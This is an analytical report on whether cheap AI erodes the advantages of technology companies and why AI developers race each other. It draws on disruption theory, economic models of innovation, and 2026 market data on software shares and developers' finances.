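# Whether AI disrupts technology companies, and what drives or slows the race between AI developers

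## The companies and what they compete for

The artificial intelligence industry consists of the companies that make specialised chips, run data centres, train AI models and build the products through which people use them. The central companies are the AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own large general-purpose models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the program does its tasks well. A general-purpose model can do a wide variety of tasks, the sense used in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A frontier developer is one whose models are among the most capable.

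People ask two main questions about these companies. One is whether AI that anyone can buy or download erodes the advantages of established technology companies, including those that build the AI. The other is why AI developers race each other, and what could slow them down if no government forces them to. The answer to one question changes the answer to the other, so both matter to investors and to people who worry about safety.

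### The layers of the industry

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the industry into five layers: computing power (chips), infrastructure (cloud computing), data tools (training data and the software for handling it), models and applications. Data tools matter least for this report's two questions, which leaves the other four layers to consider.

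Chips are at the bottom of the AI supply chain because training and running a model both require enormous numbers of simple calculations. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* explains that graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they perform thousands of calculations at once. The American company NVIDIA designs the best-known GPUs. It relies on specialists such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the Dutch toolmaker ASML and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix.

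NVIDIA sells hardware for far more than it costs to make. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, meaning it kept about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of producing the goods. More than half of the data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from "hyperscalers", the few companies with the largest data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

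Cloud companies buy chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power, either by usage or under multi-year contracts. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the established providers, and they compete with Oracle and younger firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius. The business is currently lucrative. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue doubled from a year earlier to $30.71 billion and its operating profit tripled to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

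The model layer has the best-known companies but, so far, much weaker profits. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models), Mistral in France, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI took in about $10 billion and lost $10.9 billion on an adjusted basis, according to press reports collected by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. NVIDIA's operating profit in the closest matching quarter was $77.5 billion, almost three times the two developers' combined revenue.

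*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that, in the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Because making the next model costs so much more than running the current one, a developer needs to charge a good price for each model for long enough to pay for its successor.

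Applications are the products people use, such as a coding assistant, an accounting tool, or a search engine that writes its own answers. A company that owns an application but no model pays a model developer for every use, charges its customers a subscription or a fee, and keeps the difference. Google can instead spread the cost over a search business that brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter. Developers also build applications, so a software company may have to buy from a competitor. One that builds a coding tool on Anthropic's model Claude, for example, competes with Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool for delegating programming work to Claude. Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

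### Companies in several layers

Few of the biggest companies stay in one layer. Frost and colleagues took the 20 largest AI companies at the end of 2025 and counted the layers in which each was active, including those where a company worked only for its own use. NVIDIA, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were in most or all of the five layers. For the listed American companies, they also used a language model to classify the business descriptions in past annual reports. The average company worked in two layers in the early 2000s and in three or four in recent years. Companies write those descriptions themselves, and some of the rise may only reflect how fashionable it has become to mention AI. But deals also suggest that companies have spread across layers, since the big American companies took part in nearly 70% of all deals in the market for models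 in the latest period.

Alphabet, Google's parent, is the clearest case of a company competing at several levels of the industry. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents out computing power through Google Cloud. It also trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and an app that, according to chief executive Sundar Pichai, has reached one billion users. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems to outside customers, and that these sales contributed meaningfully to the cloud unit's growth. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, is expanding towards models. In November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the site where people download many of the models with public weights.

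OpenAI and Anthropic have a narrower business of models and applications. They sell little computing power and get most of what they need from others, often direct rivals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's amended filing, which lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Nearly all of that is for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI also supply Anthropic. Some suppliers are part-owners too. Cloud companies put $15 billion into Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Google therefore gains when Claude sells well, because Anthropic then needs more of Google's machines, but loses when Claude takes a customer from Gemini.

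The developers also compete for investors' money. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, passing the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June.

### How a model reaches its users

Businesses mostly buy access through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The weights never leave the developer's control. The developer charges for both input and output by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than an English word. Kahn reported that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use. Some large customers instead reserve capacity at a fixed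 rate, which inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes as the highest-margin part of the business.

Cloud companies resell the same access and keep a share of what customers pay, which makes developers' revenues harder to compare. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the real gap between them is probably smaller than the one between $17 billion and $10 billion.

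Individuals usually pay for AI models by subscription. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and Claude Max costs between $100 and $200. A flat fee shifts the risk of heavy use to the developer, which profits from subscribers who rarely log in but can lose money on those who run the model all day.

The remaining route is to publish the model's weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then cannot meter the model's use, cut off a customer or take the model back. Most people and companies lack the hardware to run a large model, so they use a hosting company, which again charges by the token. Many hosting companies can offer the same model, so they compete mainly on price and service. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage records from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access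 to many developers' models. In those records, open models cost 90% less than closed models of comparable intelligence, although the best closed models were still more intelligent than the best open ones.

A company that gives its model away has to earn money elsewhere. Alibaba, for example, offers cloud services and its own chips alongside its Qwen models.

Rivals can also learn from a model they cannot download, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The copy is imperfect, but the method requires only the access that every paying customer has, so a frontier developer that sells its model through an API is to some degree helping its competitors train theirs.

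### Advantages that last and advantages that do not

An incumbent is a company with an established position in a particular market. Google is the incumbent in web search, where OpenAI is a challenger. OpenAI has an established position in chat assistants, which a cheap open-weight model might threaten. Disruption happens when an incumbent loses its position to rivals that use a technology or business model it is slow to adopt, and an AI developer can be the incumbent or the rival.

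A moat is investors' term for a lasting advantage that keeps rivals from competing away a company's profits. A company with the best AI model has a lead, which becomes a moat only if something stops rivals from matching the model within a few months, such as a secret training method, a supply of chips that nobody else can get, or data that only the company's own users produce. Without a moat, the likely result is commoditisation, in which rival products become interchangeable and customers choose between them on price.

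A switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. High switching costs can be a moat by themselves, since customers stay even when a rival's product is better. For models sold by API, the contractual barriers to switching look low. Kahn noted that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts without long-term commitments, which let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The practical barriers are harder to see. Rewriting a few lines of code to call another model is quick, but checking that the new model handles a thousand odd cases as well as the old one did is slow. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of companies use several models but that most still concentrate on one, and they take the use of several as a sign of experimentation. These findings are consistent both with customers who could leave but see no reason to and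 with customers who find leaving a nuisance.

### Why the two questions belong together

A race is competition in which arriving first, or staying ahead, earns a large part of the reward. In models of a race, economists call what the winner gains over the losers the prize. The longer an advantage lasts, the larger the prize. Suppose the first developer to reach a new capability earns an extra $1 billion a month until its rivals catch up. The prize is $3 billion if they need three months and $36 billion if they need three years, and a company would take far greater risks to win the larger amount. Weak moats should therefore make the prize smaller.

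A developer whose lead vanishes every few months gains less from each release, but it has to keep releasing to have a lead at all. The current competition may be only the first stage. Frost and colleagues cite research by Beraja and Buera on the life cycle of innovative industries, in which companies first compete fiercely for the market rather than in it, then many leave and the survivors face less competition. A company that expects competition to ease this way has reason to accept losses now.

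The largest possible prize comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Lawyers who draft a prospectus have good reason to list the ways a business can fail, so the claim may reflect legal caution more than the company's strategy. But a developer that believed the claim would see little point in slowing down alone.

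For such a company to slow down "without government intervention" means that no law or order compels it to, though other laws still apply. Companies can still sign contracts with each other and sue over a breach, people harmed by an AI system can still claim damages, and competition law still limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Company law also does not always require companies to put profit first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose.

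Safety rules count as intervention in this sense only if they force a developer to slow down. A requirement to publish a safety plan, for instance, does not limit how fast a company can move once it has published one. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

An agreement that a government brokers but does not enforce, such as the White House Accord, is a borderline case. It counts as voluntary because a company can leave without breaking the law. But companies may sign partly to please a government that buys their products and could regulate them later, in which case the government has still influenced their decision.

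## The argument that cheap AI dissolves established advantages

People who expect AI to bring down established technology companies usually call the process disruption. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, introduced the theory of disruption in 1995. He used the word more narrowly than most people do now, and his narrower version is useful because it predicts which challengers an established company will fight and which it will ignore.

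### What Christensen meant by disruption

*What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) describes how a smaller company with fewer resources can successfully challenge an established one. The established company keeps improving its product for its most demanding and profitable customers, until the product does more than its other customers need. An entrant then gains a "low-end foothold" by offering those other customers something simpler and usually cheaper, or a "new-market foothold" by selling to people who previously bought nothing. In the 1970s, Xerox sold expensive photocopiers to large corporations, while school librarians made do with carbon paper until new companies offered them small personal copiers.

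The incumbent does little about the entrant's product, because its best customers don't want it and the profits look small. Meanwhile, the entrant improves the product. Disruption has happened once the incumbent's mainstream customers start switching in large numbers.

A company can lose market share without any of this. Christensen calls a better product aimed at an incumbent's existing customers a sustaining innovation. His example is Uber, which went after people who already took taxis, most of whom thought its service was better from the start. Incumbents usually fight such a rival hard, since their best customers are at stake. In Christensen's study of disk drive makers, only 6% of the entrants that competed this way succeeded.

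A technology that incumbents adopt first is sustaining, even if it is a major breakthrough. When Google adds its Gemini models to its search engine to keep its existing users, AI is a sustaining innovation for Google. The same models could help a start-up sell bookkeeping software to market traders who have always used paper, which would make them part of a new-market foothold. So it makes little sense to ask whether AI in itself is disruptive.

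Open-weight models fit the low-end pattern fairly well, since they cost much less than closed models and the best of them are less capable. The frontier developers look more like the carmaker Tesla, which started with expensive cars for demanding buyers. Christensen and colleagues predicted that Tesla would face either a takeover by a larger company or a long, hard fight, because established carmakers had strong reasons to respond. A developer that sells its best model to programmers at large companies should expect the same response from the software companies already serving those customers.

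Disruption can also be slow. The steelmaker Nucor needed more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest traditional steel companies. The computer maker Compaq caught up with the industry leader, DEC, in 12 years, because its technology improved faster. AI is improving faster still, which suggests that disruption will take less time wherever the pattern applies.

Even the theory's supporters disagree about how well researchers have tested it. The 2015 article lists more than a dozen industries in which studies have confirmed the theory's main elements. But in *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) complained that empirical research had rarely engaged with its key parts.

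### Four premises

The popular argument about AI is broader than Christensen's theory, because it doesn't require the entrant to start with neglected customers. It goes like this:

1. An incumbent's advantage rests on things that were costly to build, such as code, expert staff and years of added features.
2. AI makes those things cheap.
3. Entrants get the same AI on the same terms as incumbents.
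4. Incumbents are slower to use it.

If all four are true, entrants can soon offer a comparable product at a lower price. In early 2026, investors took this idea seriously enough that funds of software shares fell by 30%, according to Immerman and Rodriguez (2026) in *Good news*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They think the investors were wrong, but their firm makes money by backing software companies, so the essay is best read as an investor's position, not evidence.

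The expense of writing code may never have been what protected software companies. Free open-source alternatives to most major business programs have existed for years, as Morningstar notes in *What AI means for US software companies’ moats*. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers, grew large anyway. Its buyers were also paying for reliability, support, documentation and constant updates.

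Much of that is also labour, though. A company that downloaded a free program still needed people to install it, adapt it and fix it at any hour, and a company without such people was right to pay Salesforce. If AI agents can do that work, the history of open source is less reassuring. A long record of not losing customers' data is harder to produce cheaply. Morningstar thinks the fears are overblown, but it cut the time it expects the moats of the companies it downgraded to last from 20 years to 10.

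There is good evidence that AI makes it cheaper to start a company. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied more than 12 million companies registered in China between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into cells of about 5 square kilometres and compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city, before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new companies per quarter than the others, which comes to about 51,000 companies a quarter, or 6.0% of all new companies in China. The whole increase came from small companies, and fewer large ones started up.

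However, a registered company may never find a customer. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and users vote on it. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023 and had roughly doubled by 2025, growing much faster among people working alone than among teams. But 97% of the solo products launched after ChatGPT had no update within a year, up from 95.1% before. Teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%, even though their share of all launches fell.

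Kim and colleagues conclude that the hard part is no longer building a first version but developing it into something good. This is the best objection to the claim that AI makes an incumbent's assets cheap, because AI makes prototypes cheap and incumbents sell finished products. The evidence for it is modest. People working alone still took almost half of the top-ten places, and votes soon after a launch may partly measure how many friends the founders have. The data also stop in July 2025, when coding agents were much weaker than those on sale now. And a single good challenger is enough to put an incumbent in trouble.

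### Equal access and slow incumbents

Morningstar points out that incumbents, like entrants, can use AI to develop faster. If equal access speeds everyone up by the same amount, the leading company stays ahead. Access may not be quite equal, though. Immerman and Rodriguez argue that where a company spends more on computing than on staff, the largest buyers of tokens get lower unit costs. Incumbents also have more users, whose data can improve an AI product and attract still more users. *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls the result the "concentration effect" and contrasts it with a "democratization effect", in which cheap tools give small firms abilities that only large ones used to have.

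The reply is that a fall in development costs gives the most help to companies that haven't yet paid them. Suppose a product once took $50 million to build and now takes $2 million. The incumbent spent its $50 million long ago and can't get it back, while an entrant that could never have raised $50 million can now start. A discount on tokens is small by comparison. The incumbent may well add features faster, but customers who already have all the features they need won't pay much for more.

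Surveys contradict the claim that incumbents are slow, at least if large firms can stand in for incumbents. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 37% among companies with at least 250 employees and less than 20% among those with four or fewer, according to a summary of the bureau's figures by Your AI Reference (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which used data from the same survey, found that between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI.

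But most small businesses are firms like restaurants and plumbers, not start-ups trying to replace a software company, so their low use of AI is weak evidence about the challengers an incumbent should worry about. Using AI is also much easier than changing what a company sells. A large company can give every employee a chatbot and still refuse to offer a product that would undercut its existing ones. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

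### Seven sources of lasting advantage

The seven kinds of moat in business strategist Hamilton Helmer's book *7 Powers* provide a more detailed way to check the argument. Immerman and Rodriguez go through the list and conclude that most of them will survive AI. The list is a problem for the popular argument because none of the seven is simply a product that was expensive to write.

Of the established advantages, AI most clearly weakens switching costs. Agents can move a customer's records to a new supplier, rewrite the connections to other programs and test the result. Even Immerman and Rodriguez accept that companies whose customers stay only because leaving is difficult will face more pressure.

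They think process power, meaning ways of working that rivals can't copy quickly, may be the strongest moat. Their example is Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers and learns a law firm's templates, review steps and preferences. That looks more like a switching cost, because the law firm stays to avoid the trouble of teaching a new supplier its habits. An agent that can read ten years of the firm's documents might learn them in an afternoon. Process power in the stricter sense, such as a factory's accumulated skill at making things with few faults, is probably safer.

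Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, should change little. A start-up can copy the features of the design program Figma, but it won't have a customer's designers, engineers and marketers already working in its product. The effect on brands is harder to predict. When there are many unfamiliar products, a trusted name becomes more valuable to nervous buyers, but an AI purchasing agent told to find the lowest price may ignore the name.

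A cornered resource is something valuable that rivals can't get, such as a private collection of medical conversations. AI makes good private data more valuable because companies can do more with it. It makes businesses that only gather public information and present it neatly less valuable, since anyone can now do that.

Larger companies often have lower unit costs, and cheap AI weakens one source of this advantage while creating another. Software companies used to spread a large development bill over many customers, which matters less as the bill shrinks. But serving one more customer used to cost almost nothing, whereas an AI product uses computing power for every request, so a large company that buys computing more cheaply gains a new advantage.

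The seventh source, counter-positioning, mainly helps entrants. It means adopting a business model that an incumbent could copy only by damaging its existing business. Zendesk sells customer-service software and charges for each human agent who uses it. Its challenger Decagon charges for each conversation its AI handles. Immerman and Rodriguez argue that Zendesk can't easily do the same without losing revenue from its per-agent fees. Economists have studied incumbents' reluctance to damage their existing business for more than sixty years.

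### Who has more reason to innovate

Kenneth Arrow's classic analysis, *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), compares what a monopolist and an outside inventor would each gain from an invention that lowers the cost of making a product. If the monopolist earned a profit of P before the invention and would earn P′ after it, it gains only P′ − P. The outsider had no profit to lose, so it gains the full P′ if the invention is good enough to make the old method irrelevant. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

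Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its current product and would earn 120 from a new one. If nobody threatens the incumbent, it gains only 20 by innovating. An outsider who replaced it would gain 120. If the new product costs 50 to develop, the outsider will develop it and the incumbent won't, even if the incumbent's engineers are just as good.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market, so it had no reason to fear a rival. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, which Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, an incumbent and an entrant compete for a patent on the new product, and whoever spends more wins. If entry would leave each company with 40, the incumbent gains 80 by getting the patent first, because it earns 120 instead of 40. The entrant gains only 40, so the incumbent is willing to outspend it.

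The incumbent wins this contest whenever a monopoly earns more than the two competitors would earn together, here 120 against 80. It usually does, because competition lowers prices. But if the new product would make the old one worthless, the entrant wouldn't have to share the market. Each company would then gain 120 by winning, so the incumbent would have no more reason to spend than the entrant.

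Both results can hold for the same company at different times. Let p be the chance that an entrant will arrive if the incumbent does nothing. Doing nothing then earns the incumbent 100 with probability 1 − p and 40 with probability p, so its expected gain from innovating is:

120 − [100(1 − p) + 40p] = 20 + 60p

This is 20 when entry is impossible and 80 when it is certain. It exceeds the entrant's 40 when p is greater than one third, so an incumbent will try harder than its challenger only if it takes the threat of entry seriously. If the entrant would take the whole market, the formula becomes 20 + 100p, which stays below the entrant's 120 unless entry is certain. Gilbert describes a more sophisticated model by Jennifer Reinganum in which the incumbent also invests less than the challenger when discovery is uncertain and the new product makes the old one obsolete.

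### Which result fits AI

Patenting a technology first protects an incumbent only if the patent keeps others out. Gilbert lists the conditions: the biggest spender must be almost sure to win, the patent must give complete protection, and there must be no other way into the market. The companies must also be unable to trade the patent rights afterwards. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if they can, an entrant that is better at research always wins the patent race.

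Few AI applications meet these conditions. An accounting company that launches an AI bookkeeper can't stop ten start-ups from launching their own, so it can't earn the 80 in the example just by moving early. Arrow's result fits better, especially early on, while the old product still makes good money and the threat looks distant. It fits best where AI replaces what a company charges for, as with support software sold per seat. Once entrants are clearly in the market, the incumbent will lose some of the old profit whatever it does, so protecting that profit is no longer a good reason to wait.

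An incumbent is in a stronger position where AI adds to its existing product. It can sell both the old and new versions and charge different customers different prices. Gilbert cites work showing that this can be worth more to a monopolist than the new product alone is worth to an entrant. Google, for example, can show ordinary search results, AI answers and advertisements to the same person.

Gilbert and Newbery's result fits best where a company can buy up something scarce, for example by reserving chips years in advance, signing an exclusive contract for data or acquiring its one serious challenger. It is therefore more relevant to developers of frontier models, who need huge amounts of computing power, than to companies that sell bookkeeping software.

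If everyone can copy the new product, nobody earns the 120 for long and most of the benefit goes to customers. Gilbert describes one situation in which the first company is protected even without a patent. A second company would have to pay for its own research, and competition would then push the price down to cost, so it never enters the market. Cheap AI weakens that protection because a second company that spends very little on development risks little by trying.

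*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) estimated how much each of these forces affected disk drive manufacturers' decisions from 1981 to 1998, in the industry where Christensen developed his theory. Incumbents had lower costs than entrants and strong reasons to move first, yet they innovated less. The replacement effect, their reluctance to take sales from their own products, explained at least 57% of the gap. The figure may not carry over to AI because disk drives are physical goods, but the result shows that the replacement effect can hold back even companies with these advantages.

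### Do companies that invest in AI pull ahead?

The most detailed peer-reviewed study of AI investment and company growth suggests that AI increases concentration. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used employees' résumés to measure the share of AI specialists at 1,052 listed American companies outside the technology sector, and compared changes in that share between 2010 and 2018 with changes in the companies' size.

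A company whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than another's had 19.5% more growth in sales over eight years, 18.1% more in employment and 22.3% more in market value. The extra growth came with new products, as measured by trademarks and patents, and there was no sign of lower costs or higher productivity.

The researchers checked whether investing in AI led to growth or whether successful companies simply hired more AI specialists. Companies that invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and their sales rose two to three years afterwards. Some companies had also long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research before businesses cared about it. The growth in AI staff that came from those ties was associated with a 32% increase in sales, even after the researchers allowed for the companies' earlier growth and location.

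With the full set of controls, the effect on sales was about 20% for the largest third of companies, 18% for the middle third and zero for the smallest. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. For each standard deviation of extra investment, the largest company's market share rose by 1.4 percentage points. With controls, that estimate is only weakly significant, and it may not be causal.

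These numbers come from a period when a company that wanted AI had to hire scarce specialists and train models on its own data, which favoured large companies. Proponents of the cheap-AI argument say that companies no longer need to do this. The study also covered only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it leaves out the start-ups that are expected to disrupt them. It is strong evidence that the earlier kind of AI helped large companies, but much weaker evidence about AI that anyone can rent by the token.

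Newer work suggests that size may matter less when companies can buy AI ready-made. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) tracked when companies installed AI products instead of counting their AI specialists. Companies that adopted AI later filed more patents than those that didn't, and the effect was not concentrated among larger companies. Morse and Nain (2026) found that companies that build AI into their own innovations grow faster in output and employment. Neither result contradicts Babina and colleagues outright, because a small company can file more patents, or even grow, without taking customers from the market leader.

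## What has happened to software companies

Software was the first industry in which investors bet large sums that cheap AI would remove established companies' advantages. Most software companies sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the web and pay for by subscription. They usually charge per "seat", meaning each employee who uses the program. AI threatens this business because it can write a rival program cheaply and do the work of the employees whose seats customers pay for.

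### The fall in software shares

Software shares fell by about 35% between July 2025 and April 2026, according to Morningstar's *AI in Software Industry*. One of the sharpest drops came after January 30, 2026, when Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. One plug-in reviewed contracts and sorted non-disclosure agreements. LegalZoom lost nearly 20% of its value, Thomson Reuters lost about 15%, and RELX lost 14%, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. RELX owns the legal database LexisNexis. *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) put the loss across technology shares at $285 billion in 24 hours. By February 10, the S&P 500 software and services index had lost about $1 trillion in two weeks, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional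 SaaS offerings questioned* (2026).

Software shares fell again on April 9 after Anthropic held back the wide release of a powerful model (Reuters, *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears*, 2026). At its lowest point that month, the index was more than 26% below its late-January level. It began to recover in late June, and by October 6 it was up 5% for the year, according to Jose's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026). By then, analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 20.6% in 2026, up from a forecast of 13.8% at the end of March.

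A wider fall in technology shares in November left the software index slightly down for the year, but individual companies' shares moved very differently. By late November, the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72% and 89% respectively, while Salesforce and Adobe had each lost more than 30%, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had lost 58%. These figures come from *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Herbert, 2026), a Financial Times article published in Arabic.

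Professional investors disagree about which software stocks deserved to fall. Morningstar's *What Top Investors Think of the US Software Apocalypse* quotes the fund manager Mark Schmehl, who thinks the industry's high margins depended on a shortage of programmers that no longer exists. Another manager, Mark Casey, thinks investors have been unfair to Salesforce, because its customers keep their records in its software and run their daily work through it.

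### What a share price measures

A share price is an estimate of all a company's future profits, with distant profits counting for less than near ones, so it can fall by a third before any customers leave.

The moat downgrades at Morningstar, which halved the expected life of some companies' advantages from 20 years to 10, are a good illustration. Suppose an advantage earns a company an extra $100 million a year, and investors discount future money at 10% a year. The value today of n years of those profits, in millions of dollars, is:

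100 × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ) / 0.1

That comes to $851 million for 20 years and $614 million for 10, a fall of 28%, even though the company earns the same amount in both cases this year and for the next nine. When Morningstar downgraded these companies, it noted that customers were renewing as often as before. Morningstar used to be almost certain that the companies would earn unusually high returns over the next decade, and now considers it probable. A few companies, including Microsoft, Guidewire and Tyler, kept its top rating.

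Valuations also fell across the industry. *Sector spotlight* (Candy and Harrison, 2026), a JPMorgan report, covers 172 listed software companies. The median company was worth 5.5 times its annual revenue in 2025 and 3.7 times in the first half of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 2016. At the lower multiple, a company needs almost 50% more revenue to be worth what it was before. Profit margins rose over the longer period, but median revenue growth, which was 29% around the time interest rates began to rise, slowed to 13%. Some of the fall in value therefore probably reflects an older slowdown that had little to do with AI.

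Investors' expectations can also be badly wrong. In February 2026, cybersecurity shares dropped after Anthropic launched Claude Code Security. Oliver Wyman's *Surviving and thriving in the AI-driven SaaS landscape* cites this as an example of a sell-off with unclear logic. Nine months later, cybersecurity companies were among the best performers in the industry because customers were spending more to protect themselves from attackers who use AI.

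### Event studies

An event study is meant to isolate the effect of news on a share price. It compares how the price moved around the date of the news with how it would normally have moved, given how a benchmark moved on the same days.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applied this method to 31 companies around February 24, 2026, after Anthropic had promoted Claude as a way to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. Shares in eight companies that earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems, including IBM and Accenture, fell by 6.4% relative to the benchmark from February 23 to February 25. Excluding February 23, they fell by only 0.9%, so most of the fall happened that day, when the news first spread. Shares in banks, insurers and payment companies fell by 2.6%, even though cheaper modernisation ought to help them.

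The study is small, and its author calls it exploratory. It also can't show how much AI news hurts software companies in general, because its benchmark consisted of seven software and infrastructure companies, including Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit. If AI news made those companies fall too, subtracting the benchmark removes that effect from the result.

A larger study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), suggests the opposite. It examined 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Over the day of a release and the next five trading days, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by an average of 1.7%, or 0.9% after adjusting for other known patterns in returns. So investors usually treat a new model as good news for companies exposed to AI. But the exposed group isn't limited to software companies, and some companies in it may have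 done poorly despite the average.

AI developers are also vulnerable to cheap AI. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in its rivals Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also train models but have other large businesses, had no significant loss, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). These are raw price changes, not adjusted for other news.

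### Revenue, renewals and seats

If AI is disrupting software companies, their results should eventually show it. Salesforce is a useful case because it is large, charges per user and has had a terrible year on the stock market. Its revenue rose 13% to $11.63 billion in the quarter ending October 31, 2026, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026).

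Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) notes that $470 million of that growth came from Informatica, a data company that Salesforce had acquired. Without Informatica, revenue grew by between 8% and 9%, compared with 9% in the same quarter a year earlier (Salesforce, 2025). The underlying business has therefore kept growing at about the same rate throughout the panic. Salesforce's operating margin also improved, from 21.3% to 22.8%, although free cash flow fell by a third.

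The outlook is a little weaker. Salesforce expects revenue growth of 8% to 10% in the next quarter, including its acquisitions, and its shares fell more than 10% when it published that forecast. Chief executive Marc Benioff called the company's seats "durable", which is reassuring but not quantified.

Renewals are the most direct sign of whether customers are leaving. Gross retention, the share of last year's subscription revenue that a company keeps from the same customers, excluding any extra purchases, averaged around 90% or better across the industry in February 2026, according to Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped*. Net retention, which includes extra purchases, had stalled, and some companies reported slower growth in seats. Bain describes a customer that used to need 500 seats and now buys 450, with an AI agent doing the rest of the work. If all its customers made similar cuts, a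 company could lose 10% of its revenue without losing a customer.

Retention rates are also slow to show customers' decisions to leave. A customer one year into a three-year contract can decide to leave and still count as retained for another two years. Benioff said Salesforce had lengthened contracts across all its customer segments. Longer contracts make its revenue safer but its retention rate less useful as an early warning.

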